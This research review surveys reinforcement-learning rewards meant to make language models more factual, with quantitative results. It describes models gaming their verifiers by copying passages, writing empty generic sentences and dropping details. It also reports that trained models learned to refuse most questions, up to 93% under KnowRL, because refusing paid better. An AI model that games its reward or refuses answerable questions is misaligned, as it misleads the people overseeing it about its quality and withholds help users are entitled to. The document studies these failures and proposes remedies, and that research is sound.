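With the weaker penalty, the verifier's acceptance rate and the human rating both rose by about 30 percentage points, so most of the improvement was probably real. The verifier still accepted far more summaries than the raters did, as they had instructions to reject a summary for any slight deviation. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 contained a small addition, such as a name, number or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't give his job. The verifier had accepted most of these additions, so training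 with it as the reward could not remove them.

Roit and colleagues warned that an entailment reward can lead to copied or uninformative summaries. They found little copying, perhaps because the starting model rarely copied and each summary had to condense a whole article into one sentence. The summaries more often lost detail. The researchers examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as that two arrests were "on suspicion of manslaughter", and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a vaguer one. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, eventually wrote summaries half as long as the references.

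### Why copying raises the reward

*Copying Is Not Grounding* studies longer answers written from retrieved passages, where models copy a good deal even before training. The reward is the share of an answer's sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classifies as supported. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words belong to stretches of five or more words that also occur in the passages. All other sentences count as *self-written*.

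Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ are self-written. If the verifier accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the self-written ones, it accepts $n_c s_c + n_a s_a$ sentences in total. Dividing by $n$ and writing $\rho = n_c/n$ for the share of copied sentences gives the reward:

$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

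The reward therefore increases linearly with $\rho$ whenever the verifier accepts copied sentences more often than self-written ones, as it did for every model and dataset in the study.

For example, when Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from the ASQA dataset before training, the verifier accepted 95.8% of copied sentences and 84.7% of self-written ones. An answer with three copied sentences out of ten therefore has an expected reward of 0.847 + 0.3 × 0.111 = 0.880. With nine copied sentences out of ten, the expected reward rises to 0.947, even though the self-written sentences are no more reliable. On ELI5, a dataset of open-ended questions, the gap in acceptance rates was 21 points instead of 11, so copying raised the reward almost twice as much.

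The calculation assumes that the two rates stay fixed, but they may change during training. For instance, a model may copy the claims it would otherwise have got wrong, which would also raise $s_a$. But the researchers compared answers to the same question and found that those with more copying tended to receive higher rewards.

Even a perfect verifier would reward copying as long as the model makes mistakes in its own sentences, so higher benchmark accuracy would not solve the problem. In human labels for 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth, 12.2% of self-written sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The verifier is therefore mostly right to accept copied sentences.

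### What the models learned

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. They prompted the model to answer "in your own words", but the basic reward didn't enforce this. In the table, *exact match* is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's answer. A sentence is *empty* if the verifier accepts it with only the question as evidence, and the *empty* column gives the share of accepted self-written sentences that are empty.

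| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

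With GRPO alone, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. By the end of training, 81% of answers had no sentences the model had written itself, up from 15% before training. Copying explains only part of the increase in reward, because an answer made only of copied sentences would earn about 0.958 at the original acceptance rates. The model probably earned the rest by leaving out sentences that the verifier might reject.

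Under the same training, Llama-3.1-8B learned to earn the reward with generic sentences instead of copying. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which the verifier accepts easily. The reward reached 99.8, while exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. Only 4.6% of the words were copied, so a developer who monitored only copying would have seen an apparent improvement.

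With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. On ELI5, the same model's refusal rate rose from 4.3% to 45.9%. The researchers tested only one penalty strength, 0.04. They argue that a stronger penalty would shrink the gain in reward along with the shortcuts, which follows from the formula for the best policy.

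The copying penalty subtracted 0.071 times the share of copied words from the reward. The researchers chose this weight to match the average gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ on the training questions, so that copying would no longer raise the reward. The model then refused to answer almost two thirds of the ASQA questions. The average reward was still 92.0, so the verifier must have scored most of these refusals as supported.

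Many of the refusals were wrong. One question asks about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, and the passage states that California does not tax California Lottery winnings but does tax those from elsewhere. Qwen3.5-4B refused to answer after training with either penalty. Before training, it had answered that California "does not tax lottery winnings". That is too broad, and such mistakes make self-written sentences riskier than copied ones.

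DPO also increased copying. The share of copied words rose to 44.9% even when training used only pairs of answers with nearly equal amounts of copying. One likely reason is that the verifier also favors sentences that resemble the source without copying it. Among non-empty self-written sentences, it accepted 91.4% of the third that were most similar to a passage sentence and 74.8% of the third that were least similar.

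### Authored-Sentence Credit

GRPO adds to the problem by giving every sentence the advantage of the whole answer, so training reinforces the copied and empty sentences in a high-scoring answer along with the good ones. Among sentences from untrained models whose probability GRPO would have changed, it would have raised the probability of copied sentences almost as often (72.0%) as that of supported, non-empty sentences the models wrote themselves (75.5%).

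*Authored-Sentence Credit* (ASC), the remedy that the paper proposes, gives each sentence its own credit and its own advantage. A sentence has to pass three tests:

1. Less than half of its words are in stretches copied from the passages.
2. The verifier gives it a probability of support below 0.5 when the question replaces the passages as evidence.
3. The verifier gives it a probability of support above 0.5 when the passages are the evidence.

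A sentence that fails any test gets a credit of 0. For one that passes all three, the credit depends on $p$, the probability of support from the third test:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The credit is 0.58 at a probability of 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at 1, so sentences that the verifier accepts confidently earn more than those that barely pass.

ASC then pools the sentences of all eight answers to a question. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of all their credits, and $\epsilon$ as a small constant, the advantage of sentence $s$ is

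$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Every token in the sentence receives this advantage. The token that ends an answer receives zero, so the reward doesn't directly encourage the model to stop early.

To illustrate with the food company, suppose there are only two answers in the group, the first with three sentences and the second with two:

| Answer | Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | Advantage with ASC | Advantage with GRPO |
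|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company expects further growth in 2026 | Copied | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | Revenue rose by $24 million to $412 million | Passes, $p = 0.9$ | 0.85 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1 | The company was in business in 2025 | Empty | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | Frozen food brought in most of the extra revenue | Passes, $p = 0.75$ | 0.58 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 2 | The company also opened two factories | Unsupported | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |

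The verifier accepts all of the first answer and half of the second. GRPO therefore reinforces the copied and empty sentences in the first answer and discourages the sound sentence about frozen food in the second. ASC reinforces only the two sentences that pass every test.

A sentence without credit can't have a positive advantage, because credits are never negative and a credit of 0 therefore can't exceed the group's mean. The sentence's advantage is $-\mu/(\sigma+\epsilon)$, which is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit and zero otherwise. The proof doesn't cover sentences that pass the tests by mistake. If the verifier wrongly accepts a self-written sentence, ASC gives it credit and may reinforce it.

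### Results from other judges and from people

The researchers trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which they had not used in training. They compared ASC with the two penalties and with a *sentence reward*, which also gives each sentence its own advantage but lacks the first two tests and the graded credit. All the methods in this comparison included a KL penalty. The averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five datasets were:

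| Training | Errors in self-written sentences | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Words copied | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| KL penalty only | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Copying penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

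The copying penalty had by far the lowest error rate, but mainly because the model refused most questions. ASC was the only method that both reduced errors and increased the number of supported self-written sentences in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The median reduction in error rate was 38%, and the median increase in supported sentences was 46%.

Both figures come from models other than the verifier used in training. Gemma-4-31B, a larger language model from another family, counted a sentence as an error only when it rejected the sentence with near certainty, a rule the researchers chose using human labels. The 770-million-parameter *MiniCheck* model counted the supported sentences. It is closely related to the training verifier, so its agreement is weaker evidence than Gemma's. AlignScore, another small checker, found a larger share of self-written sentences supported after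 ASC training in 19 of the 20 combinations.

Human annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences after ASC training. They checked one self-written sentence from each version of Llama-3.1-8B for 250 ELI5 questions, without knowing which version had written it. They judged 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a relative fall of 25%. Gemma's verdicts for the same model and dataset imply a fall of 38%, but the human sample is small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

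It is less clear that ASC improves answers overall. Gemma chose the trained model's answers over the original model's 51.0% of the time, counting ties as half, and a second LLM judge did so 49.1% of the time. People preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, with the rest tied. This difference could also be due to chance. ASC still did better than the alternatives. Training with only the KL penalty gave a higher average reward than ASC (92.7 against 90.6), but both LLM judges chose the original model's answers more often than the trained model's.

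### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers removed one part of ASC at a time and retrained Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copying test, the share of copied words rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, above its level before training. Errors in sentences the model wrote itself fell on three of the five datasets, but it also wrote fewer supported sentences of its own. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

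When each sentence instead received the advantage of its whole answer, the model wrote more supported sentences but made more errors on four of the five datasets. Replacing graded credit with pass or fail raised the error rate on all five, though by less than one percentage point. Two ASC runs that differed only in random seed had error rates of 4.5% and 3.4% on ASQA, so the benefit of graded credit is uncertain. The return of copying is probably too large to be explained by such variation.

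### What the method does not cover

ASC uses one verifier for both the support test and the test for empty sentences. The copying test only compares strings, so it misses close paraphrases. Since the verifier is biased toward sentences that resemble the source, a model could learn to change just enough words to pass. This did not happen on a large scale. ASC produced fewer near-copies than the original model in 17 of the 20 combinations, and a smaller share of its self-written sentences fell just below the copying threshold (9.2% against 11.3%). The problem might still appear with longer training or a more capable model.

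The method also discourages correct refusals. Gemma classified the passages as not answering the question in 85.4% of the cases where the original models refused. After ASC training, the models answered most of these questions anyway. Gemma rated the trained model's answer above the original refusal in only 32.3% of 181 such pairs, again counting ties as half. This would be a serious fault in a financial or medical system, where the search often misses the relevant document. The researchers suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals.

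The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, and each competing method had only one training run per model. Roit and colleagues found that their smallest model was the most prone to shortcuts, but larger models may also be better at finding subtle ones, so it is hard to predict how ASC would work at a larger scale.

### When users want quotations

Some researchers see copying as a solution to unsupported statements. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) builds on a system that answers questions only with passages taken word for word from its sources, which rules out invented statements. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, train models to copy more. They found that, among the six models whose answers appear in RAGTruth, those that copied more had fewer unsupported passages.

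For each of 365 questions, the researchers generated ordinary answers and answers that relied heavily on copying. They filtered these for support, relevance and fluency, and used a language model to choose the best. Where the correct answer was known, they appended it to the best copying answer and wrong answers to the other copying answers. They then trained the models with DPO to prefer the best answer.

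They tested the training mainly on FaithEval, which checks whether a model follows its source by using passages that contradict common knowledge. The trained Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer to 92.6% of the questions, compared with 68.1% for the best competing method. However, 241 of the 365 training questions also came from FaithEval, although none of them was in the test. Copying explained only part of the improvement. On another dataset, accuracy fell when the researchers left out the copying answers, but it often fell further, almost to the untrained model's level, when they left out the appended correct answers.

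Copying helped most when the source contained a clear answer. On biomedical questions where experts had readily agreed, Llama-3.1-8B was 84.6% accurate when copying and 76.8% accurate with an ordinary prompt. On questions where the experts had at first disagreed, the figures were 44.9% and 46.4%. Long and colleagues explain that ambiguous evidence may contain no sentence that settles the question. They also warn that a model trained to copy will repeat any errors in its sources.

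Whether users prefer quotations depends on what they need. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had people evaluate seven systems whose outputs ranged from lists of quotations to freely written answers. Freer writing increased perceived usefulness by as much as 200%, but it reduced the share of properly cited sentences by up to 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the sources. Respondents to a separate survey of 200 people preferred search engines to language models without citations for high-stakes questions. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found a similar trade-off in four commercial systems, where more accurate citations were associated with lower perceived usefulness. The paper suggests that some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited.

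These findings support clearly marked quotations more than the copying that models learn from an entailment reward. Worledge and colleagues note that quotation marks separate the source's words from the system's, so a reader only has to check that the quotation isn't taken out of context. The copied sentences in the published examples from *Copying Is Not Grounding* have no quotation marks, and some differ from the source by a few words.

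In the experiment in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the model that copied most gave far fewer of the correct answers than before. This suggests the paper is wrong to concede that an ordinary faithfulness reward already works well where users want quotations. A program can check that a quotation is exact without an entailment model, so a reward for quoting should instead measure whether the chosen passage answers the question.

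## Rewards redesigned to resist exploitation, in finance and elsewhere

Authored-Sentence Credit changes which sentences earn a reward but keeps an entailment classifier as the judge. Other researchers have changed the unit the verifier checks, the formula that turns verdicts into a reward, or the verifier itself. One team designed its reward for financial answers.

### Counting wrong facts in financial answers

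Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to describe financial data from retrieved documents. They wanted to prevent errors such as binding errors, in which a real figure is given with the wrong date. In their example, a document reported that the Chinese distiller Kweichow Moutai had earnings of 70.86 yuan per share as of 31 March 2025, but Qwen3-8B gave the date as 15 May.

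Their method, RLFKV, splits each answer into *knowledge units* with four parts: an entity, a metric, a value and a date. A unit that lacks any of these is invalid. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, does the splitting with the help of a dictionary of financial metrics, then labels each unit as consistent with the documents or not. If $e$ units are wrong, the faithfulness reward is

$$r_f = e^{-\eta\,\min(e,\gamma)}$$

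The first $e$ on the right is the mathematical constant, $\eta$ sets how fast the reward falls, and $\gamma$ is the number of errors after which it stops falling. A second reward, $r_i$, is 1 if the answer has at least as many units as the untrained model's answer and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of the two.

The paper gives no values for $\eta$ and $\gamma$, so the following example assumes 0.5 and 4. Suppose the untrained model's answer about the food company contains six units:

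| New answer | Faithfulness reward | Count reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six units, all correct | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Six units, one wrong | 0.61 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Six units, all wrong | 0.14 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Five units, all correct | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Changing the constants would not change the order of the last two rows. The faithfulness reward is always above zero, so every answer with enough units earns more than 0.5, while answers with too few earn at most 0.5. Six wrong figures therefore earn more than five correct ones. The formula discourages short answers very effectively, but a model that is unsure of a sixth fact earns more by guessing than by leaving it out.

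Yin and colleagues trained the models by GRPO on 4,000 examples and tested them on FDD, a public set of 1,461 questions about shares, and on FDD-ANT, their own set of 2,000 questions about shares, funds and economic indicators. GPT-4o counted the units and rated each answer 100 if fully correct, 60 if partly correct and 0 if it had significant errors.

| Model and reward | FDD rating | FDD units | FDD-ANT rating | FDD-ANT units |
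|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 80.0 | 11.4 | 80.5 | 6.5 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 83.2 | 10.3 | 81.4 | 7.0 |
| Both rewards | 83.6 | 11.7 | 82.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 86.5 | 13.4 | 90.2 | 10.8 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 89.0 | 12.0 | 91.9 | 11.2 |
| Both rewards | 89.5 | 13.5 | 93.3 | 12.3 |

Ratings rose by 1.6 to 3.6 points with both rewards, and the answers did not lose units. The count reward was necessary on FDD, where both models gave fewer facts without it. On FDD-ANT they gave more facts even without it, so the pressure towards short answers was mild. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

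### What this design leaves open

A policy could satisfy the unit count with easy statements, because the count includes every unit, however trivial. It could copy closing prices and trading volumes from the documents and leave out the comparison that the user asked for. This is an inference from the formula, since Yin and colleagues did not measure relevance or copying. The four-part format does exclude sentences such as "The company was in business in 2025", which have no value to check.

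They also did not compare Qwen3-32B's verdicts with human labels, so its ability to detect a wrong period or accounting item is unknown. Their analysis of the errors that remained on FDD-ANT gives some reason for doubt. Missing dates made up 55% and wrong dates 28%, the latter often because of relative expressions or confusion between fiscal and calendar years. The other 17% were numerical, mostly poor rounding. A unit without a date should have failed the check, so Qwen3-32B may have filled in missing dates from the context and passed the units. Or it may have flagged them correctly, and the policy had not yet learned to add the dates. The analysis has no category for figures attached to the wrong accounting item, perhaps because such errors were rare or because nobody detected them.

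The evaluation is partly independent of the reward. GPT-4o was not used in training and judged whole answers on a different scale, so the higher ratings are unlikely to come only from quirks of Qwen3-32B. But no person rated the answers, and both language models could miss the same error, such as a wrong date. The unit counts are weaker evidence of quality, because training directly rewarded the number of units.

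### Training only on answers that a program can check

In *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (September 2026), Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues avoid unreliable verdicts in one part of their training by using only questions that don't need a neural verifier. They trained a small classifier to find questions whose answer is a number, a multiple-choice option or a short pattern that a few lines of code can check. On validation data, 98% of the questions it selected were suitable, and it found 92% of the suitable ones.

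They then used GRPO with these program checks as the reward for correctness. On 778 questions from FINESSE-Bench, which covers professional finance exams, trading and calculations from company reports, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 56.0% to 59.0% and Qwen3-4B from 61.0% to 64.0%. Each gain is about 23 questions, which is only slightly beyond what chance could explain for a single model, but the same gain in both models is more convincing.

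In another run, the reward came from an LLM judge that compared final answers with reference answers, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gained only 0.4 points, or three questions. This is weak evidence about which reward is better, because the Gemma model already scored 79.2% after earlier fine-tuning and the researchers trained it only on questions it had failed in at least three of four attempts.

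Program checks work for a much narrower range of tasks because, like VeriFin, they can't handle qualitative claims. They also check only the final answer, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question gets the same reward as sound reasoning. Hayrapetyan and colleagues did not measure whether the reasoning improved or whether it followed from the evidence.

### An all-or-nothing reward for whole answers

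Outside finance, several groups have kept open-ended answers and tried to make the reward harder to exploit. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, attribute the exploitation to partial credit. If the reward is the fraction of claims that are supported, a model can increase it by adding true but irrelevant statements or by making vaguer claims. Their reward, Binary RAR, is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

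The policy itself answers from memory and never sees the documents. For each training prompt, the researchers stored up to ten web pages in advance. A search then selects eight passages for each answer, and Qwen3-32B compares the whole answer with them in one pass. Because this skips splitting the answer into claims, it is two to four times faster than VeriScore, a reward based on the share of supported claims. It still required four copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

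| Training reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | Answer quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The model mostly removed false statements and kept true ones. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model said "I don't know" 55% of the time after training. When the researchers made it answer anyway, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

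An all-or-nothing reward encourages short answers more than a reward that averages over claims. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting the documents, an answer with ten claims earns the all-or-nothing reward 60% of the time and one with thirty claims only 21% of the time, although the expected share of correct claims is 95% for both. Chen and colleagues tested for this shortcut and found that the policy wrote short, uninformative answers with a KL penalty of 0.001, and that a penalty of 0.003 prevented this. Their main run with Qwen3-8B nevertheless used 0.001, so the right strength probably depends on the model.

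They also tried three variants: VeriScore converted to pass or fail, the share of claims without a contradiction, and a 0-to-10 rating from the same verifier. The policy exploited all three, through style or through correct but less relevant statements. A pass-or-fail reward is therefore not enough, and having the verifier judge the answer as a whole also seems to matter.

Yin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about partial credit. Their graded reward led to better ratings than a version that gave 1 to answers without errors and 0 to the rest. The two results are compatible, because adding correct statements raises the share that VeriScore measures but does not reduce the number of wrong units that RLFKV counts. An all-or-nothing reward also gives a model no credit for reducing its errors from six to one.

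The main weakness of Binary RAR is that its verifier is instructed to pass any claim the documents don't mention. A model could therefore replace contradictions with invented claims that can't be checked against the documents. Chen and colleagues did not test for this directly, but their evaluation of long answers counted unsupported claims as wrong, and the error rate still fell. The weakness would be more serious in finance. If the food company's filing didn't explain its growth, any explanation that the filing didn't contradict would receive the full reward.

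### Discounting verdicts that don't depend on the evidence

A verifier can also reach its verdict without using the evidence, as Deng and colleagues found by deleting the sentences it cited. In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a similar deletion during training to decide how much each verdict should count.

GPT-4o first splits the policy's reasoning into small facts and marks the words that express each one. The HHEM detector then gives each fact a probability of support $h$, which FARCA rescales to a score $r = 2h-1$ between −1 and 1. Next, FARCA deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and calculates a new score $r'$. The weight of the verdict is

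$$w = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{|r-r'|-0.16}{0.2}\right)}$$

where 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data. The factual reward is the average of $w\,r$ over all facts. The weight also adjusts the advantage of the words that express the fact. If $A$ is the advantage of the whole answer, those words receive

$$(1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|$$

A well-supported fact in a poor answer can therefore still have a positive advantage. These invented cases show how the weight works:

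| Fact | Support at first | Support after deletion | Weight | Contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in one evidence sentence | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
| Stated in two evidence sentences | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.35 | +0.28 |
| Invented | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.32 |

In the second row, the verdict is sound, but FARCA discounts it because the evidence is repeated, as when a filing gives revenue in both a table and the text. The third row is more worrying because an invented fact has no supporting sentence to delete, so its score hardly changes and FARCA reduces the penalty to about a third. In this example, stating facts earns a higher reward than stating none as soon as 29% of them are of the first kind and the rest are invented. Without the weights, the break-even point would be 53%. The method may also encourage copying, because a sentence copied from the evidence would usually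 get the full weight. These are inferences from the formula. Xie and colleagues report that the weights stayed varied throughout training, but not whether the policy learned to exploit them.

In their pilot study, verdicts that changed more after the deletion were more accurate for all three verifiers they tried, including MiniCheck. They then trained two 3-billion-parameter models. Over four tests of factual accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 25.4 with FARCA and 23.2 with rewards only for correct answers and format. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 20.6 and 18.0, respectively.

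Some of this improvement may have another cause. Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, was also ten points higher with FARCA (63.2 against 53.2), although the mathematics training had no factual reward. Versions of FARCA with one component removed still scored at least 61.0. The FARCA runs may therefore have differed from the others in a way the paper doesn't describe. Comparing FARCA with its reduced versions avoids this problem. In that comparison, removing the evidence weights lowered the factual average by 0.9 points. The method also takes a lot of computation, because GPT-4o has to process every factual sentence in every sampled answer and the verifier scores each fact twice.

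### Replacing the verifier with word counts

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, argue that neural verifiers are slow and may have the same knowledge gaps as the policy. Their method, CorVer, trains models to answer factual questions from memory. It uses a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to extract the first subject and object from each sentence, then uses an index to count how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia. The reward for each sentence is −0.2 for no co-occurrences, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to 19 and +0.1 for 20 or more. The reward for the final answer is 2 if it is correct and −1 otherwise.

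The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. Counts are a weak signal, but they can catch errors that a language model misses. For example, GPT-4o-mini accepted the claim that Ronkonkoma has the ZIP code 11777 (the correct code is 11779), but the count for the wrong pair was zero. This is one of three selected cases, and the paper does not compare overall error rates.

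CorVer needs far less compute than the other designs. Averaged over Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, training took 1 hour and 49 minutes on one GPU, compared with about 10 hours for FSPO, which checks sentences with HHEM. Average accuracy on five sets of questions was 35.5% with CorVer, 32.0% with FSPO and 30.5% without training. In a separate test with Llama-3.2-3B, removing the corpus reward lowered average accuracy from 37.7% to 32.6%, so the counts contributed to the gain.

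The counts ignore how the subject and object are related. The sentence "Michigan won the championship by defeating Seton Hall 80–79" earned +0.1 because the two names occur together 389 times, and the same sentence with the teams swapped would presumably have earned as much. CorVer also ignores everything after the first subject-object pair in a sentence. One sentence about the 1975 Stanley Cup earned +0.1 although it gave the wrong date and number for the deciding game. Fan and colleagues tried checking every pair in a sentence and, separately, including the relation in the search terms. Each change lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 66.2% to about 61%, though each result comes from a single run.

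A policy could exploit the counts by filling its reasoning with well-known names. Fan and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, but they found that some of Llama-3.1-8B's new mistakes involved familiar background that led the answer away from the question. Using a separate evaluator, they also found that 85.0% of the facts stated in Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning were supported after training, compared with 83.7% before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

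The method would be a poor fit for company accounts. New figures are missing from an older corpus, so correct statements about them would lose reward. For older figures, the revenue of two years may occur equally often near the company's name, in which case the counts could not detect a figure matched to the wrong year.

### Rewarding support between the steps of a search

A model can also reach the right answer while ignoring the documents it found. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied this in Search-R1, a model that alternates between reasoning and searching. Its training rewarded only correct final answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, an LLM judge rated only 56% of Search-R1's reasoning steps after a search as faithful to the retrieved text.

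Their method, VERITAS, keeps a reward of 1 for a correct answer and adds as much as 0.05 for reasoning based on the text just retrieved. To judge that reasoning, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples. VERITAS can also add as much as 0.02 if the final answer appears word for word in the last reasoning step. The researchers had considered using the large NLI model from *TRUE* for this check, but it often rejected sound steps because the answers were only a few words long.

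Adding only the reward for using retrieved text raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 43.1% to 44.7%. Three runs with different random seeds scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the gain is small but probably real. The share of reasoning steps that rested on the retrieved text also rose, from 60.8% to 69.7%, but this result is less certain because Zhou and colleagues used the same 14-billion-parameter model for the training reward and the evaluation. The check on the last step seems to have been unnecessary, since 86.9% of answers passed it without the extra reward and 86.5% passed when that reward was the only addition.

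The researchers tested the risk of introducing the reward too early. In the main runs, they rewarded only correct answers for the first pass through the training data, then phased in the other rewards. When they rewarded the use of retrieved text from the start, the model scored higher on that measure (76.6%), but its accuracy was only 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, but the evidence is limited. Accuracy was still no lower than Search-R1's, and the model may have explored fewer ways to find answers. They did not test whether the model copied retrieved sentences into its reasoning, and copied sentences would probably pass the check. VERITAS also requires a lot of data and computing power, with 27,000 labelled examples for the reward model and 32 GPUs for the experiments.

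### How much of the reward depends on the factual check

These methods differ greatly in how much a policy can gain by exploiting the check. In some of them, a known correct answer determines most of the reward:

| Method | Reward from the factual check | Reward from a known correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLFKV | Half of it (the other half depends on the number of units) | None |
| Binary RAR | All of it | None |
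| FARCA | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| CorVer | −0.2 to 0.1 | −1 to 2 |
| VERITAS | 0 to 0.07 | 0 to 1 |

In the earlier expected-reward example, a policy could earn 0.85 by making only false claims of a type the verifier tends to accept. Under VERITAS, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.07, no matter how badly the verifier errs.

GRPO weakens this protection in CorVer because it magnifies small differences in reward within a group. If all 16 answers to a question are correct and have the same format reward, word count is the only difference between them. Such groups may be common, because CorVer's training data include, by design, questions that the model used for selection could already answer. VERITAS avoids this problem by using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that does not compare answers to the same question.

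Both methods need questions with known answers. A question such as why a company's margin fell has no reference answer, so the reward for answering it still depends mainly on the verifier.

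## Replications and checks by judges not used in training

Most training results so far come from the people who designed the method, and they usually chose the test as well. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues rebuilt five published methods and compared them on one test. All five train a language model to make fewer false statements when it answers without documents. Binary RAR and FARCA are not among the five.

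The methods differ mainly in what they reward:

- FLAME (2024) uses DPO to prefer answers with a higher share of supported claims. For requests that don't depend on facts, it ranks answers by how well they follow the instruction.
- FactAlign (2024) labels an answer good if its score beats the model's own average, and bad otherwise. The score combines the share of supported claims with their number. FactAlign also labels single sentences.
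- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, plus or minus 1 for format. A wrong answer can recover up to a point if the reasoning contains supported facts, which Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, count with a DeBERTa NLI model.
- FactGRPO, from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, adds up the share of supported claims, a bonus for their number, and a bonus if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference model's.
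- FAITH, which is unrelated to the financial benchmark of that name, estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question and writes this estimate into the prompt. The reward, from −2 to 2, depends on the estimate as well as the answer.

### Results in the original settings

Amatya and colleagues first tested each method under conditions close to those in its original paper, and none of the methods' results fully reproduced. FLAME made biographies more accurate than standard training did, but by 2.6 points rather than the 5.6 in the original paper. The original paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, with an LLM judge preferring FLAME's answers to a conventionally trained model's 51.2% of the time. In the reproduction, the figure was 37.7%.

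FactAlign's released model beat its starting model, but a version that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves got worse. They had left out some general training data, and FactAlign had also reported a small drop in performance without it. For FAITH, reinforcement learning raised precision by 0.33 points, compared with a published gain of 1.20 points.

KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was reproduced but means little because the score leaves out refusals. The released model's score rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, a slightly larger gain than the published one. But the model refused 93% of the 500 questions, up from 10%, and gave only two correct answers, down from nine before training.

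The reward makes refusing attractive. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and its reasoning earns no partial credit, the expected reward for answering is

$$2p-(1-p) = 3p-1$$

A refusal always earns 1, so refusing is better whenever $p$ is below two thirds. Four of the five new training runs ended with nearly 100% refusals. The fifth, the only one to combine a lower learning rate with an initial round of training on examples, refused about 0.2% of the time.

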